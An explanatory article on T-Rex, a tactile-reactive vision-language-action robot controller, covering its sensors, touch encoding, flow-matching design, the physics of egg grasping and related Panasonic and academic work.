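# Faster touch response for robot hands: the T-Rex system from UC Berkeley, NVIDIA, Panasonic and partners

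## What was announced and the problem it addresses

T-Rex, short for Tactile-Reactive Dexterous Manipulation, is an AI system that controls two robot arms with five-fingered hands. Like many current robot systems, it plans movements from camera images and a written instruction. It then uses touch to correct those movements about four times per plan. Researchers at UC Berkeley, the chipmaker NVIDIA, Stanford University, Panasonic, Sapienza University of Rome and the Italian company ItalAI published the work in June 2026. They tested the system on twelve tasks, including moving an egg, opening a lock and screwing in a light bulb.

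The general press covered it five months later as a Panasonic story. On 11 November, Marcin Kusz reported in Spider's Web's *Robot dostał zmysł dotyku. Teraz potrafi obchodzić się z jajkami* (2026), a Polish article about a robot that can now handle eggs, that scientists working with Panasonic had built a system that responds to touch almost instantly, and that success in tests had risen from 35 to 65%. Both figures come from the research paper, *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), but they belong to different systems. T-Rex scored 65%, while EgoScale, the best of six rival systems, scored 35% and has no sense of touch. Both scores are averages that include partial credit. The two systems also differ in more than their speed of response, so the gap between their scores does not measure the benefit of a faster touch response.

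The Hugging Face page for *T-Rex* (2026) dates the paper to 15 June 2026, and its first author, Dantong Niu, announced it on X four days later. On 21 August, Jim Fan, a co-author who works at NVIDIA, posted links to a project website and an open dataset (Fan, 2026). The August release covered the model and about half of the recorded robot data, according to humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA and Berkeley open source T-Rex tactile robot model*, which draws on Fan's account. Some of the data may have been online earlier, because a blog post dated June, *[Paper Notes] T-Rex* (2026), mentions a public release of about the same size, though its writer may have updated the post later.

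The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), an annual research meeting held in Austin from 9 to 12 November, prompted the November coverage. Spider's Web reported that the team would present its results there. The June paper does not mention a conference, so that news report is the only evidence for the presentation, which would imply that reviewers had accepted the work.

### Who did the work

The paper has 34 authors. Twenty list UC Berkeley as an affiliation, ten list NVIDIA, three list Sapienza, two list Stanford and one, Konstantinos Kallidromitis, lists Panasonic. The three joint first authors, Niu, Zhuoyang Liu and Zekai Wang, all list Berkeley, and Niu also lists NVIDIA. Fan credited Niu with leading the project and named Trevor Darrell, a Berkeley professor, as co-adviser.

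Panasonic supplied one author. According to the paper's acknowledgments, Yusuke Kato of Panasonic also helped collect part of the training data, and the company provided funding to Sapienza University, one of the partners. A reader who knew only the November headlines would probably take T-Rex for a Panasonic system, but judging by the paper, it is mainly a Berkeley and NVIDIA one.

NVIDIA's part is easier to trace. T-Rex takes its first training stage, on video of people using their hands, from EgoScale, and 11 of the T-Rex researchers also co-wrote the EgoScale paper earlier in 2026. Much the same group therefore built both T-Rex, which scored 65%, and EgoScale, which scored 35%. They presumably knew how to get good results from EgoScale, so the comparison is fairer than one with a system they had to rebuild from someone else's description. However, nobody outside the group ran the comparison.

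The team used a Vega-1, a two-armed robot made by Dexmate, and fitted it with two Wave hands made by Sharpa. Each hand has 22 joints that move independently and a touch sensor in every fingertip.

### Panasonic's interest in contact

Panasonic had worked for several years before T-Rex on robots that touch objects. In 2023 it described a method for tuning a robot's force control, which Panasonic's Masashi Okada, Ryo Okumura and Mayumi Komatsu developed with Tadahiro Taniguchi, a professor at Ritsumeikan University. Force control lets a robot regulate how hard it presses as well as where it moves. Someone has to choose the settings carefully, because a robot that is too stiff scratches or crushes what it touches and one that is too slack fails to do the job.

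The following year Panasonic (2024) announced the Diffusion Contact Model, which applies generative AI to the same problem. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from random noise and refine it step by step. Panasonic used one to help robots learn contact-rich tasks faster and perform them more accurately. The company said it was motivated by labor shortages. It argued that industrial robots were spreading, but that many jobs in factories and services involve contact with people and objects. T-Rex generates its movements with flow matching, a closely related method, but its model is far larger and also takes in camera images and language.

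Panasonic (2025) later presented UniEgoMotion, developed with Stanford researchers, which uses first-person video and the path of the head to estimate how a person is moving and forecast what they will do next. T-Rex's first training stage also uses first-person video. In May 2026, Panasonic (2026) reported that CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, had accepted two of its papers, including one on efficient spatial recognition.

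By then these projects had become part of a company strategy known as "physical AI", meaning AI that works through sensors, devices and machines instead of staying inside software. Panasonic's chief technology officer discussed the idea with Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor and outside director of the company, in Panasonic's *Outside Director/UTokyo Professor × Group CTO* (2026). Panasonic also created the post of group chief AI officer in 2026, held by Akira Sakakibara. He wants the public to see Panasonic as a leading AI company within three years and is building the effort around a research division for AI and robotics, 大河原 (2026) reported on 1 December in *パナソニックHD・榊原グループCAIOが語る新たなAI戦略*.

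Robots are central to those plans. Panasonic intends to start producing humanoid robots by 2029, according to Ведомости's *Panasonic планирует начать производство человекоподобных роботов к 2029 году* (2026). In early December, around the RoboNext 2026 show in Osaka, the company explained how robots with physical AI would help it reach a ten-year technology vision from 2024, according to DIGITIMES's *Panasonic揭實體AI發展藍圖 以機器人技術實現10年願景* (2026). Panasonic probably joined the Berkeley-led project because the humanoids it plans to sell will need hands that can do useful work.

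The need extends beyond Panasonic. People still assemble most products by hand, and they still move goods around logistics centers and prepare food in factories. JST CRDS's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 システム・情報科学技術分野* (2026), a survey of research fields from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, treats manipulation, the skilled handling of objects, as the common obstacle to automating this work. Factories have moved from mass production to making many products in small numbers, which makes assembly harder to automate. Japan has lost assembly plants to countries with lower wages, and the survey attributes this loss to an underlying cause, immature manipulation technology.

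### How a learned robot policy works

For decades, engineers approached robot manipulation by writing equations for the geometry, motion and forces of the robot and the object, then computing what the robot should do. JST CRDS notes that Japan led the world in this approach. It works well when the engineer knows the object's shape, weight and stiffness in advance, and less well in a kitchen, where these are often unknown.

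T-Rex uses a newer approach, in which the robot learns its behavior from examples. The learned program, called a policy, takes the robot's current sensor readings, such as camera images and joint angles, and outputs a movement command. To train a policy, a person typically steers the robot through a task many times while a computer records the readings and movements together. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for a given set of readings comes close to what the person did.

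A policy trained this way on one task learns only that task. If it has handled only white eggs on a gray table, it may fail with a brown egg in a carton. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is meant to reduce this problem. It is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. It is built on a model that has already learned from large numbers of images and texts, so the robot demonstrations do not have to teach it what an egg looks like or what "wipe" means.

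Early VLAs such as RT-2 (2023) and OpenVLA (2024) produce movements as tokens, the small units in which a language model produces text. Later ones, such as π0, NVIDIA's GR00T N1 and T-Rex, have a dedicated component called an action expert that outputs movements as continuous numbers. Research groups in 2025 and 2026 commonly train a large pre-trained VLA further on demonstrations of a particular task. For T-Rex, Niu and colleagues used about 100 demonstrations per task.

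Companies are putting VLAs into commercial machines too. In June 2026 the service-robot maker Bear Robotics agreed to buy Kinisi Robotics, whose wheeled humanoid grasps, places, sorts and carries objects in industrial, logistics and hospitality settings. In its press release *ベア・ロボティクス、キニシ・ロボティクスを買収し、エンドツーエンドの物理AIロボティクスプラットフォームを完成させる* (2026), Bear Robotics lists Kinisi's own VLA among the assets.

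Most current VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements predicted at once. In T-Rex, a chunk has 16 steps, and each step is a list of 62 numbers that set how far the two wrists move and the angles of the 44 finger joints. Large models are slow, but with chunks the computer can work on the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, so the arm moves smoothly instead of halting after every step. The drawback is that by the last step of a chunk, the robot is acting on an image from at least 15 steps earlier.

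This weakens the feedback loop, the cycle in which a controller measures the effect of its last command and uses the measurement to correct the next one. A driver keeps a car in its lane this way by watching the road, but a driver who looks up only once every few seconds can drive safely only on a straight and empty road. A feedback loop can remove an error only if the error shows up in the measurement and grows slowly enough for the next cycle to correct it.

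### Why cameras fall short once the fingers close

Reaching for an egg meets both conditions. The egg stays still, the hand moves through empty air, and an error of a few millimeters does no damage and shows up in the next image. A policy that receives a new image once per chunk can do this well.

Once the fingers touch the shell, errors grow much faster. Kusz gives the example of a glass that starts to slip while a robot is lifting it. Spider's Web reports that T-Rex plans about 5 times a second and makes touch corrections about 20 times a second. An object in free fall drops roughly 20 centimeters in a fifth of a second, the time between plans, and a little over 1 centimeter in a twentieth, the time between corrections. Friction slows a glass sliding between fingers, but if the glass speeds up steadily, it still slips one sixteenth as far in a quarter of the time. The actual delays are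 longer because the sensors, computer and motors all take time.

A robot hand has less margin for error when squeezing an object than when the object slips. An eggshell hardly gives way, so if a finger moves too far, almost all the extra distance turns into force, apart from what the fingertip's soft skin absorbs. The controllers that drive the joints have a much faster feedback loop than the policy, but they usually hold each joint to a target position. If the policy has placed that target slightly inside the egg, a position controller pushes harder when the shell resists. Fast motors therefore do not make up for a policy that is slow to change the target.

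When a hand closes around an object, it also hides the point of contact from cameras at every angle. To reduce this problem, Niu and colleagues mounted a camera on each wrist to capture what the one on the robot's head might miss, and aimed the wrist cameras so that the palms would not block the fingers. The extra cameras help locate the fingers, but they do not measure force. At the team's resolution of 640 by 360 pixels, a fingertip resting on an egg would look nearly the same as one about to crack it. Niu and colleagues list changes in force, tiny slips and local deformations among the signals that vision-based training leaves out.

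Separate work at the University of Tokyo supports the point. The project summary *力触覚モダリティの解釈及び手応えを理解する行動生成モデルの構築* (2026) describes VLAs as unreliable when the camera's view is blocked or when a job needs delicate force. The project added readings of force over time so that the model could detect the characteristic resistance of an electrical terminal sliding into place. On a real robot, this raised the success rate by more than 20% over a version that relied on vision alone. The robot also became better at recognizing that it had finished, which cut the wait before its next task from as much as 18.19 seconds to 4.87 seconds or less. The test covered only terminal insertion, where the feel of the part is unusually informative, so the size of the gain may not carry over to handling eggs or playing cards.

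Adding touch to a VLA is hard partly because the datasets that large robot models learn from are almost entirely visual. Recording enough touch data to train such a model from scratch would require people to steer robot hands for a very long time, which Niu and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

The other difficulty is timing. Several earlier VLAs treat touch as one more input next to the images. If the model still runs at the pace of its vision component, even fresh touch readings cannot change an action chunk that is already under way. Many systems also use only a single touch reading at a time, which shows the pressure on a fingertip at that moment but not whether it is rising or falling. A robot often needs that information to tell a firm grip from a failing one. Extra inputs can even reduce performance. When the team fed force readings into π0.5, an existing VLA, its average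 score fell.

Reactive Diffusion Policy, a system another group published in 2025, already processed touch faster than vision by combining a slow planner with a fast controller that responds to touch. That group trained it one task at a time and used it with parallel grippers, which hold an object between two flat jaws. Niu and colleagues set out to build the same combination into a large pre-trained model and apply it to hands with ten fingers in total, each finger with its own stream of touch readings.

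## What the fingertips measure and how the model reads it

### The force range for holding an egg

A robot that lifts an egg between two fingertips relies on friction. Each finger presses inward with a force N, and friction on each side can then carry a load of at most μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction between skin and shell. The two sides together have to carry the egg's weight W, so 2μN must be at least W:

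N ≥ W / (2μ)

A 60-gram egg weighs 0.59 newtons. If μ is 0.5, an assumed value for soft skin on a dry shell, each finger must press with at least 0.59 newtons. Condensation on a cold egg could halve μ and double the minimum to 1.18 newtons. Acceleration matters less. Accelerating the egg upward at 2 meters per second squared raises the minimum from 0.59 to 0.71 newtons.

The eggshell's strength sets the upper limit on grip force. For *Sea urchin waste as valuable alternative source of calcium*, a study of laying hens' feed, researchers slowly squeezed eggs at the equator until they broke. The average breaking strength was 36 to 37 for eggs from 39-week-old hens and about 32 at 52 weeks. If these figures are in newtons, the usual unit for this test, even the lower average is more than 50 times the minimum grip. But some of the older hens' eggs probably broke at around 23 newtons, and Humanoid.Guide's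 *SharpaWave* page lists a fingertip strength of over 20 newtons, so the hand can get close to the limit.

An egg may be harder to hold than these numbers suggest, because the squeezing test is gentler than many real contacts. In *The avian egg exhibits general allometric invariances in mechanical design*, for example, the researchers squeezed each egg between two steel plates closing at a thousandth of a millimeter per second. Slow compression is the most common direct test of shell strength, according to *Non-Destructive Eggshell Strength Assessment Using Hertz Contact Theory Part I*, even though the practical concern is whether eggs survive impacts on their way to the consumer.

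A robot finger can cause an impact too. If it is still moving when it meets the shell, the fingertip and shell have to absorb its kinetic energy by deforming. Suppose the finger has effective mass m and speed v, and the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k. Setting the kinetic energy ½mv² equal to the spring's energy F²/(2k) gives the peak force:

F = v√(mk)

With an assumed effective mass of 0.1 kilograms and an assumed speed of 0.2 meters per second, the force peaks at 20 newtons against a hard contact that yields 0.01 millimeters per newton. Soft skin that yields 0.25 millimeters per newton reduces the peak to 4 newtons. If the arm is also moving and the effective mass is ten times larger, the peak force against the hard contact is 63 newtons and the egg breaks.

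Touch feedback comes too late to prevent such a peak. Even with the soft skin, the lighter finger reaches its maximum force about 8 milliseconds after contact, but T-Rex's training data contain only one touch reading every 33 milliseconds. The policy therefore has to learn to approach slowly, and touch becomes useful once the finger has landed.

The direction of the load also matters in an impact. Sutanto, Abu-Qbeitah and colleagues tested eggs on their sides and on their ends in *Challenging common notions on how eggs break*. Peak forces were similar, MIT News reports, but eggs on their sides absorbed more energy and cracked less often when dropped from the same height. A robot that pinches an upright egg between thumb and finger presses on its sides, which is a slight advantage.

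An egg breaks under less force when the pressure is on one point, because a shell fails where it bends most. When the steel plates squeezed eggs from end to end, the shell almost always cracked at the pointed end, where bending stretched its inner surface. A hard corner concentrates the load and bends the shell more sharply. Cooks crack an egg by pressing on one small spot, as Brendan Unikewicz, one of the egg researchers, points out in The Brighter Side of News' *Science myth cracked*. A robot could crack an egg this way by accident if it pushed the egg against the rim of a tray or touched it with the edge of a fingertip. The soft pad of the fingertip instead wraps around the curve and spreads the load.

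A small error in a finger's target position also changes the grip force. With the stiffness values assumed above, a target 0.25 millimeters too deep adds 1 newton through soft skin but 25 newtons through a hard contact, provided the joint holds its position firmly. Robots without touch often compensate for uncertainty by gripping harder than necessary, according to Tech Briefs. This could work for an egg, since its safe range of grip force is wide. It would work less well for a tube of toothpaste or a thin plastic cup, which deforms under loads that an egg survives.

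### The robot and its fingertip sensors

Niu and colleagues kept the wheels, torso and head of the Dexmate Vega-1 still, which left 58 moving joints in the arms and hands, including seven in each arm. Sharpa, founded in 2024 and based in Singapore, announced mass production of the Wave hand in December 2025, and Humanoid.Guide lists the hand at $50,000. Sharpa also supplies the hands for the reference humanoid of NVIDIA's GR00T program, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field.

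Each Wave fingertip contains a miniature camera that faces the inside of the soft skin. When the skin presses against an object, the camera's image changes, and software estimates the contact from the image. *A soft thumb-sized vision-based sensor with accurate all-round force perception* (Sun, Kuchenbecker and Martius, 2021) describes an earlier sensor of this general type. That sensor has a single layer of rubbery material molded over a stiff frame, with one camera inside, and uses a neural network to convert the camera's images into a map of contact forces. For forces between 0.03 and 2 newtons, the estimates were accurate to about 0.03 newtons in size and 5 degrees in direction.

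The skin has to be soft to measure force accurately, as well as to avoid breaking the egg. A developer of another robot touch sensor explained to ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, that a surface that is too rigid can change the force it is meant to measure.

Sharpa's announcement, *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production* (RoboticsTomorrow, 2025), lists more than 1,000 tactile pixels per fingertip and a precision of 0.005 newtons, which is less than 1% of the minimum grip force for the egg. But a precise sensor can still be inaccurate, so it may reliably detect a change of 0.005 newtons while misreading the total force by much more.

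*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the Wave's touch sensors a range of 30 newtons, a rate of 30 to 180 readings per second and a delay of 20 to 50 milliseconds. Cameras usually limit the rate of such sensors. The fingertip in *Minsight* (2023), for example, is limited to 60 readings per second only by its camera's frame rate. Niu and colleagues recorded touch at the Wave's lowest rate, 30 times per second, to match their cameras and the program that recorded the demonstrations. The motors' control loop runs at 300 cycles per second but does not use the touch readings.

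### What each signal adds to the camera view

The project's *T-Rex Dataset* page lists three kinds of touch data for each of the ten fingertips: the raw image from the internal camera, a deformation map and a wrench. The policy uses only the map and the wrench.

A wrench is six numbers, the force along three axes and the torque about each of them. The force pressing into the skin shows how firmly the finger is holding the object. The force along the skin shows how much load friction is carrying, which a camera cannot see. In the egg example, each fingertip carries half the weight, or 0.29 newtons. If the finger presses with 0.59 newtons, the ratio of sideways to inward force is 0.5, and the egg is about to slip. At 1.2 newtons, the ratio is about 0.25, and the grip has a comfortable margin. Torque shows whether the object is twisting against the fingertip, as a key does in a stiff lock.

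The wrench adds up the load over the whole fingertip, so very different contacts can produce the same six numbers. For example, a pencil point and a flat block can produce the same wrench if each presses on the center of the pad with 1 newton. The deformation map distinguishes them by showing how far the skin has moved inward at each point on a 240 by 240 grayscale grid. The pencil leaves a small, deep dent and the block a wide, shallow one. For an egg, the map could show that a safe total force is concentrated on a dangerously small patch. It can also show the edge of a card or the pattern carved into a face-down mahjong tile.

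The *T-Rex Dataset* card on Hugging Face describes both the wrenches and the deformation maps as estimates. If the software misreads the image from inside the fingertip, the policy receives the wrong force or shape.

Experiments with the same hands show that this information can help when the fingers block the cameras' view. In *Spatially-anchored Tactile Awareness for Robust Dexterous Manipulation*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) mounted two Wave hands on a different pair of arms and tested the robot on fanning out playing cards, screwing in a light bulb and plugging a USB-C cable into a phone in mid-air. A policy with cameras but no touch succeeded in 32% of trials on average. Adding the touch images raised this to 43%, and success on the light bulb task rose the most, from 45% to 70%.

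Policies scored zero on the USB plug, which completely hides the port as it approaches, both with and without touch images. When Huang and colleagues combined each touch image with the position and orientation of its fingertip, calculated from the joint angles, the success rate rose to 35% for the plug and 77% on average. The policy apparently needs information about where an edge lies relative to the hand as well as whether a finger has touched one. Several of the researchers work at Sharpa, which has an interest in showing what its sensors can do.

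### From force readings to codes

T-Rex uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, so it has to convert these signals into tokens, which here are lists of numbers. It handles the recent history of force, the current force and the deformation map separately.

The force history is the last 16 wrenches from each finger, covering about half a second at the recording rate. A temporal convolutional network processes them by sliding small filters along the sequence, each of which responds to a short pattern, such as a sudden rise or a steady decline. The network shortens the sequence in two steps and averages what remains, turning 16 readings of six numbers into one list of 256 numbers. All five fingers share the same filters, but a learned label identifies the finger, since a thumb and a little finger usually have different roles in a grip.

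The next step replaces the 256 numbers with the closest entry in a codebook of 64 learned lists. If z is the network's output and e₁ to e₆₄ are the entries, the system picks the eₖ with the smallest distance ‖z − eₖ‖. Half a second of force on one finger thus becomes one of 64 codes. The codes are unlabeled, but one might represent a steady light pinch and another a quickly falling load.

This design is a vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. During training, a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the original 16 wrenches from the chosen code. The reconstruction error measures how much information the code has lost, and training adjusts the networks and the codebook to reduce this error. Some codes may end up with hardly any data, so the training program resets them using recent examples to help them get used.

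A history of force readings can distinguish a slipping object from a held one when a single reading cannot. Suppose the thumb is pressing on an egg with 0.8 newtons. If that force has been steady for half a second, the grip is stable. If it has been falling from 1.5 newtons over that half second, the egg will soon slip unless the fingers close.

This history can follow only changes slower than about 15 cycles per second, because T-Rex takes 30 readings per second. *The BioTac*, which describes a fluid-filled artificial fingertip, explains that slip makes the skin vibrate. T-Rex will miss or misread vibrations above that limit. *Minsight* raises the possibility of adding a separate vibration sensor to make its own sensor more sensitive to slip, although that sensor is already twice as fast as T-Rex's. T-Rex probably detects slip mostly from gradual changes in load and in the shape of the contact.

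Niu and colleagues also chose discrete codes to counter sensor drift, a slow change in the reading while the true force stays the same. A small drift shifts z slightly, but the nearest codebook entry usually doesn't change, so the policy receives the same token. If z lies at distance d₁ from the closest entry and d₂ from the second closest, any shift smaller than (d₂ − d₁)/2 leaves the code unchanged.

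A tiny drift can still switch the code if z lies almost midway between two entries, and a large drift can switch it wherever z lies. Niu and colleagues describe the codes as robust to drift, but their ablations compare task scores and do not measure how much drift the codes tolerate.

Niu and colleagues also penalized errors more heavily during strong contacts in training. For much of a demonstration, a robot's fingers touch nothing and most readings are close to zero. If every reading counted equally, the system could keep its average error low by using most of its 64 codes for slight variations of an empty hand. The weighting should leave more codes for events such as a squeeze or a slip, though it may favor firm contacts over the very light ones needed to handle an egg.

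A single code cannot preserve an exact force, because 64 codes have to cover every pattern that a finger encounters. T-Rex therefore also gives the policy the current wrench, after a simple learned conversion to the token format. The policy can then combine the code for a falling load with the current force, for example 0.8 newtons. This direct route has no codebook to absorb drift, so a sensor error of 0.2 newtons reaches the policy in full.

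### Reading the deformation map

The deformation maps go through a trimmed version of ResNet-18, a widely used image recognition network. The network's early stages respond to simple features such as edges, and later stages combine these into larger shapes. Niu and colleagues changed the input to accept grayscale, kept the first three of the four main stages and added a small layer after each one. A final step converts the result into a token.

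The researchers trained this network before the policy, as part of an autoencoder that learned to compress and reconstruct deformation maps. This training requires only the maps, without labels or successful demonstrations. They then froze the network so that policy training could not change it. Freezing leaves fewer values to learn from a limited number of robot demonstrations and prevents the network from adapting too closely to the objects in one task. The drawback is that the network may discard a detail that matters for the task but contributes little to the reconstruction.

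T-Rex then passes the tokens for force history, current force and deformation together to its tactile expert, which revises the planned movement.

### A controlled comparison of touch signals

In a November 2026 experiment, another group tested which touch signals are most useful to a robot that learns from demonstrations (Qin, Huang and colleagues, *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*). The robot had a two-jawed gripper with a camera-based touch sensor on one side. It had to turn a test tube in its grip and insert it into a holder, wipe a blackboard, and push a peg into a tight hole.

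The researchers processed the same sensor images in different ways. One policy received the raw color images. Another received the depth of the dents and the slope of the skin's surface, a geometric signal similar to T-Rex's deformation map. A third received marker flow, the sideways movement of small dots in the skin, which shows how far friction has stretched the skin. All policies learned from the same demonstrations, used the same two outside cameras and had the same basic design. Each attempted every task 30 times.

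| Input | Test tube | Blackboard | Peg | Total out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 14 | 18 | 20 | 52 (57.8%) |
| Cameras and depth | 20 | 19 | 21 | 60 (66.7%) |
| Cameras and raw touch images | 22 | 24 | 20 | 66 (73.3%) |
| Cameras and marker flow | 22 | 23 | 22 | 67 (74.4%) |
| Cameras and all three | 23 | 25 | 23 | 71 (78.9%) |

With all three touch signals, the robot succeeded 19 more times in 90 attempts than with cameras alone, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The ranking of the individual signals is much less certain. Marker flow led to one more success than the raw images and seven more than depth, differences that could easily be due to chance. The raw images also showed the dots, so a policy using them could in principle learn about sideways stretching too.

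The failures are a better clue to what each signal contributes. On the test tube and blackboard tasks, policies with depth often made good initial contact but failed once the object had to turn or slide. Policies with marker flow were less reliable at the initial grasp but better at controlling the contact afterward. This makes physical sense because depth shows where and how the skin meets an object, while marker flow shows the skin stretching sideways, which indicates how much load friction is carrying.

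T-Rex's deformation map measures depth, so the system has to get most of its information about sideways load from the wrench. The wrench gives only the total for each fingertip, whereas marker flow shows how the stretching varies across the skin. Qin and colleagues' results therefore support using both force and deformation, a combination that also scored highest in T-Rex's own ablations. Their results also suggest that T-Rex might benefit from the raw touch images in its dataset, which its policy does not use.

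Qin and colleagues then kept all three signals and changed how the policy processed them. Replacing a generic image network with one trained beforehand on touch images raised the total from 71 to 75 successes. Keeping the generic network but using cross-attention to relate the touch images to the wrist camera's view raised it to 77. Doing both raised it to 79. These gains are also small relative to the number of trials, but they are consistent with T-Rex's design, which uses a network trained beforehand on touch and a transformer that can relate touch to the camera images.

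Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure force directly, and that they processed marker flow with a different type of network from the one they used for images and depth, which may have affected the comparison. They also acknowledge testing only one sensor, one gripper and three tabletop tasks. A five-fingered hand can move an object between its fingers, so the best mix of signals for T-Rex may differ.

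### Limits of the hardware

Niu and colleagues name sensor distortion, calibration drift across devices and the lack of dense touch sensing in the palm as obstacles to further progress. Distortion matters because T-Rex takes the estimated force and shape as its input. If the skin or its image distorts in a way the estimation software does not account for, the policy has no independent touch reading to check the estimates against.

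Calibration is a practical problem for anyone using the released model. The same egg may produce slightly different readings on two Wave hands, or on the same hand after months of use. A policy trained on the Berkeley robot could then grip too hard or too gently on another. *Physical AI* notes that the Wave's sensors drift and need recalibration. Niu and colleagues removed recordings with unstable touch readings from their training data, but a robot at work cannot discard a bad reading it has already acted on. They suggest that future work could find a common representation for different touch sensors.

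The lack of palm sensors limits what the robot can detect in a full grasp. People often hold a tool handle or a deck of cards against the palm and use the fingertips to adjust it. When an object slides against the palm of a Wave hand, T-Rex can detect the movement only if it also changes the load on a fingertip.

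## The two-speed controller: a slow plan corrected by touch

An ordinary VLA would have to rerun its whole model to use a new touch reading. Niu and colleagues avoid this by generating each action chunk in two stages. One part of the model produces a partial draft of the chunk from the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller part finishes it using the current touch readings. While the robot carries out the chunk, the smaller part finishes the same partial draft again with newer readings.

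### The three experts

T-Rex consists of three transformers, which the team calls experts. Each has its own learned parameters, but they share information through attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine tokens. This design is called a mixture of transformers. In T-Rex, the type of data determines which expert processes it, so images always go to one expert and touch readings to another. In the mixture-of-experts design common in language models, a learned router instead picks an expert for each token.

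| Expert | Parameters | What it receives | What it produces | Runs per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 1.41 billion | Camera images and the instruction | Predicted features of future images | Once |
| Action | 1.41 billion | Random noise and the latent expert's context | An unfinished draft of the chunk | Once, in six steps |
| Tactile | 0.62 billion | The draft, the stored context and current touch readings | A finished chunk | Four times, in four steps each |

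The latent and action experts both use the architecture of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model from Alibaba that handles images and text. The latent expert predicts visual features, lists of numbers that summarize an image, for the near future. To make this forecast, it has to represent what is about to change in the scene, such as a hand closing on an egg. The action expert can use that representation to plan, though the robot has no direct use for the forecast itself. None of the team's ablations removes only the forecast, so its contribution is unknown.

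The action expert works only from the images, the instruction and the latent expert's forecast. It receives no touch readings, so every draft starts as a plan based on vision.

The tactile expert has less than half as many parameters as either of the others because Niu and colleagues narrowed its feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Its output is the same size as the action expert's, 16 steps of 62 numbers, so touch can change how the wrists move as well as how the fingers bend. For example, the whole arm can move down if a cloth loses contact with the plate it is wiping.

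### Flow matching

The action and tactile experts generate movements by flow matching, which helps because people often do the same task in different ways. Suppose half of the demonstrations slide a key off a book to the left and half slide it to the right. A network trained to predict a single movement with the least squared error would average the two, and the key would stay where it was. Flow matching starts from random noise, and different noise can lead to different valid movements.

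Each training example combines a demonstrated chunk A with a list of random numbers ε of the same size, 16 × 62 = 992 numbers in T-Rex. A number τ between 0 and 1 sets the proportions:

x_τ = (1 − τ)A + τε

At τ = 1 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 0 it is the demonstrated movement. As τ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from A to ε. Its velocity along that line is constant:

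v = ε − A

The network receives the mixture x_τ, the value of τ and context such as the camera images. It has to predict v from these inputs, without access to A or ε separately. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities, averaged over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ.

To generate a new movement, the computer travels the line in the opposite direction. It draws random noise, sets τ to 1 and runs the network to get a velocity. It then takes a small step against that velocity:

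x_new = x − 0.1v

After ten such steps, τ reaches 0 and x is a movement the robot can carry out. These are Euler steps, the simplest way to follow a path when only its direction at each point is known.

The predicted velocity changes as τ falls. Near τ = 1, x is almost all noise and is compatible with nearly any movement, so the velocity points toward an average of the movements that suit the images. At lower τ, x is compatible with fewer of these movements. The early steps therefore tend to determine broad choices, such as whether to slide the key left or right, and later steps determine details, such as how far the fingers close.

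### Splitting the ten steps between vision and touch

T-Rex uses vision for the broad choices and touch for the details. The action expert takes the first six steps, from τ = 1 to τ = 0.4, once per chunk. The tactile expert takes the remaining four, from τ = 0.4 to τ = 0, before the robot starts the chunk and again 4, 8 and 12 steps into it, each time with new touch readings. The team chose the split at 0.4. When it compared several splits, an intermediate one scored best.

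The robot cannot carry out the draft at τ = 0.4, because noise still makes up 40% of the mixture. So in T-Rex every movement passes through the tactile expert before it reaches the motors, even when the hands are touching nothing. A more conventional controller would finish the plan from images alone and then add a correction, such as closing a finger slightly more.

An idealized example with a single number shows how this works. Suppose the number is how far a finger closes, with 0 for fully open and 1 for fully closed. From the images, the action expert plans a closure of A = 0.50, and the random noise happens to be ε = −0.20. At τ = 0.4 the draft is:

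x = 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × (−0.20) = 0.22

The touch readings now indicate that the grip is too loose and that the finger should close to 0.60. The definitions of x_τ and v give x_τ = A + τv, so the velocity that leads to any desired endpoint is the distance from that endpoint divided by τ:

v = (0.22 − 0.60) / 0.4 = −0.95

Each step subtracts 0.1 × (−0.95), which raises the closure by 0.095. If the touch readings had matched the original plan, the velocity would have been −0.70 and each step would have raised the closure by 0.07.

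| τ | Touch confirms 0.50 | Touch calls for 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.315 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.505 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Suppose that four steps into the chunk, the grip has become slightly too firm and the touch reading requires a value of 0.55. The tactile expert goes back to 0.22 rather than adjusting its earlier output of 0.60. With a velocity of −0.825, it then moves through 0.3025, 0.385 and 0.4675 to 0.55.

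Each revision starts from the same draft, so a bad revision has no direct effect on the next one and errors don't build up. The shared draft also helps keep the movement consistent, because all four revisions start with the same leftover noise and will probably keep the same broad choice. If each revision started from new noise, the robot might begin sliding the key to the left and switch to the right halfway through.

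In the real system, the tactile expert outputs velocities for all 992 numbers at once, based on the touch tokens and the stored context, and recalculates them after every step. The system never calculates a target such as 0.60.

### How far touch can change the plan

In the example touch could have moved the finger to any position, since a large enough velocity reaches any endpoint in four steps. A trained network has less freedom, because it combines the touch readings with what the draft already reveals about the movement. Dividing the draft by 0.6 shows how much that is:

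x / 0.6 = A + (0.4 / 0.6)ε ≈ A + 0.67ε

The draft is therefore equivalent to a measurement of the planned movement with a random error of 0.67, in units where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Engineers usually scale the commands to vary about as much as the noise, and in that case touch can still change the plan considerably. With a split at τ = 0.2, the error would be only 0.25, and the draft would nearly determine the movement. At τ = 0.7, the error would be 2.3, and the draft would contain little information about the action expert's plan.

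The draft leaves less room to change the overall tightness of a grip than to change any single step. If a finger has to close further by the same amount in all 16 steps, the draft contains 16 separate measurements of that amount. Their errors partly cancel, so the error of the average falls from 0.67 to about 0.17.

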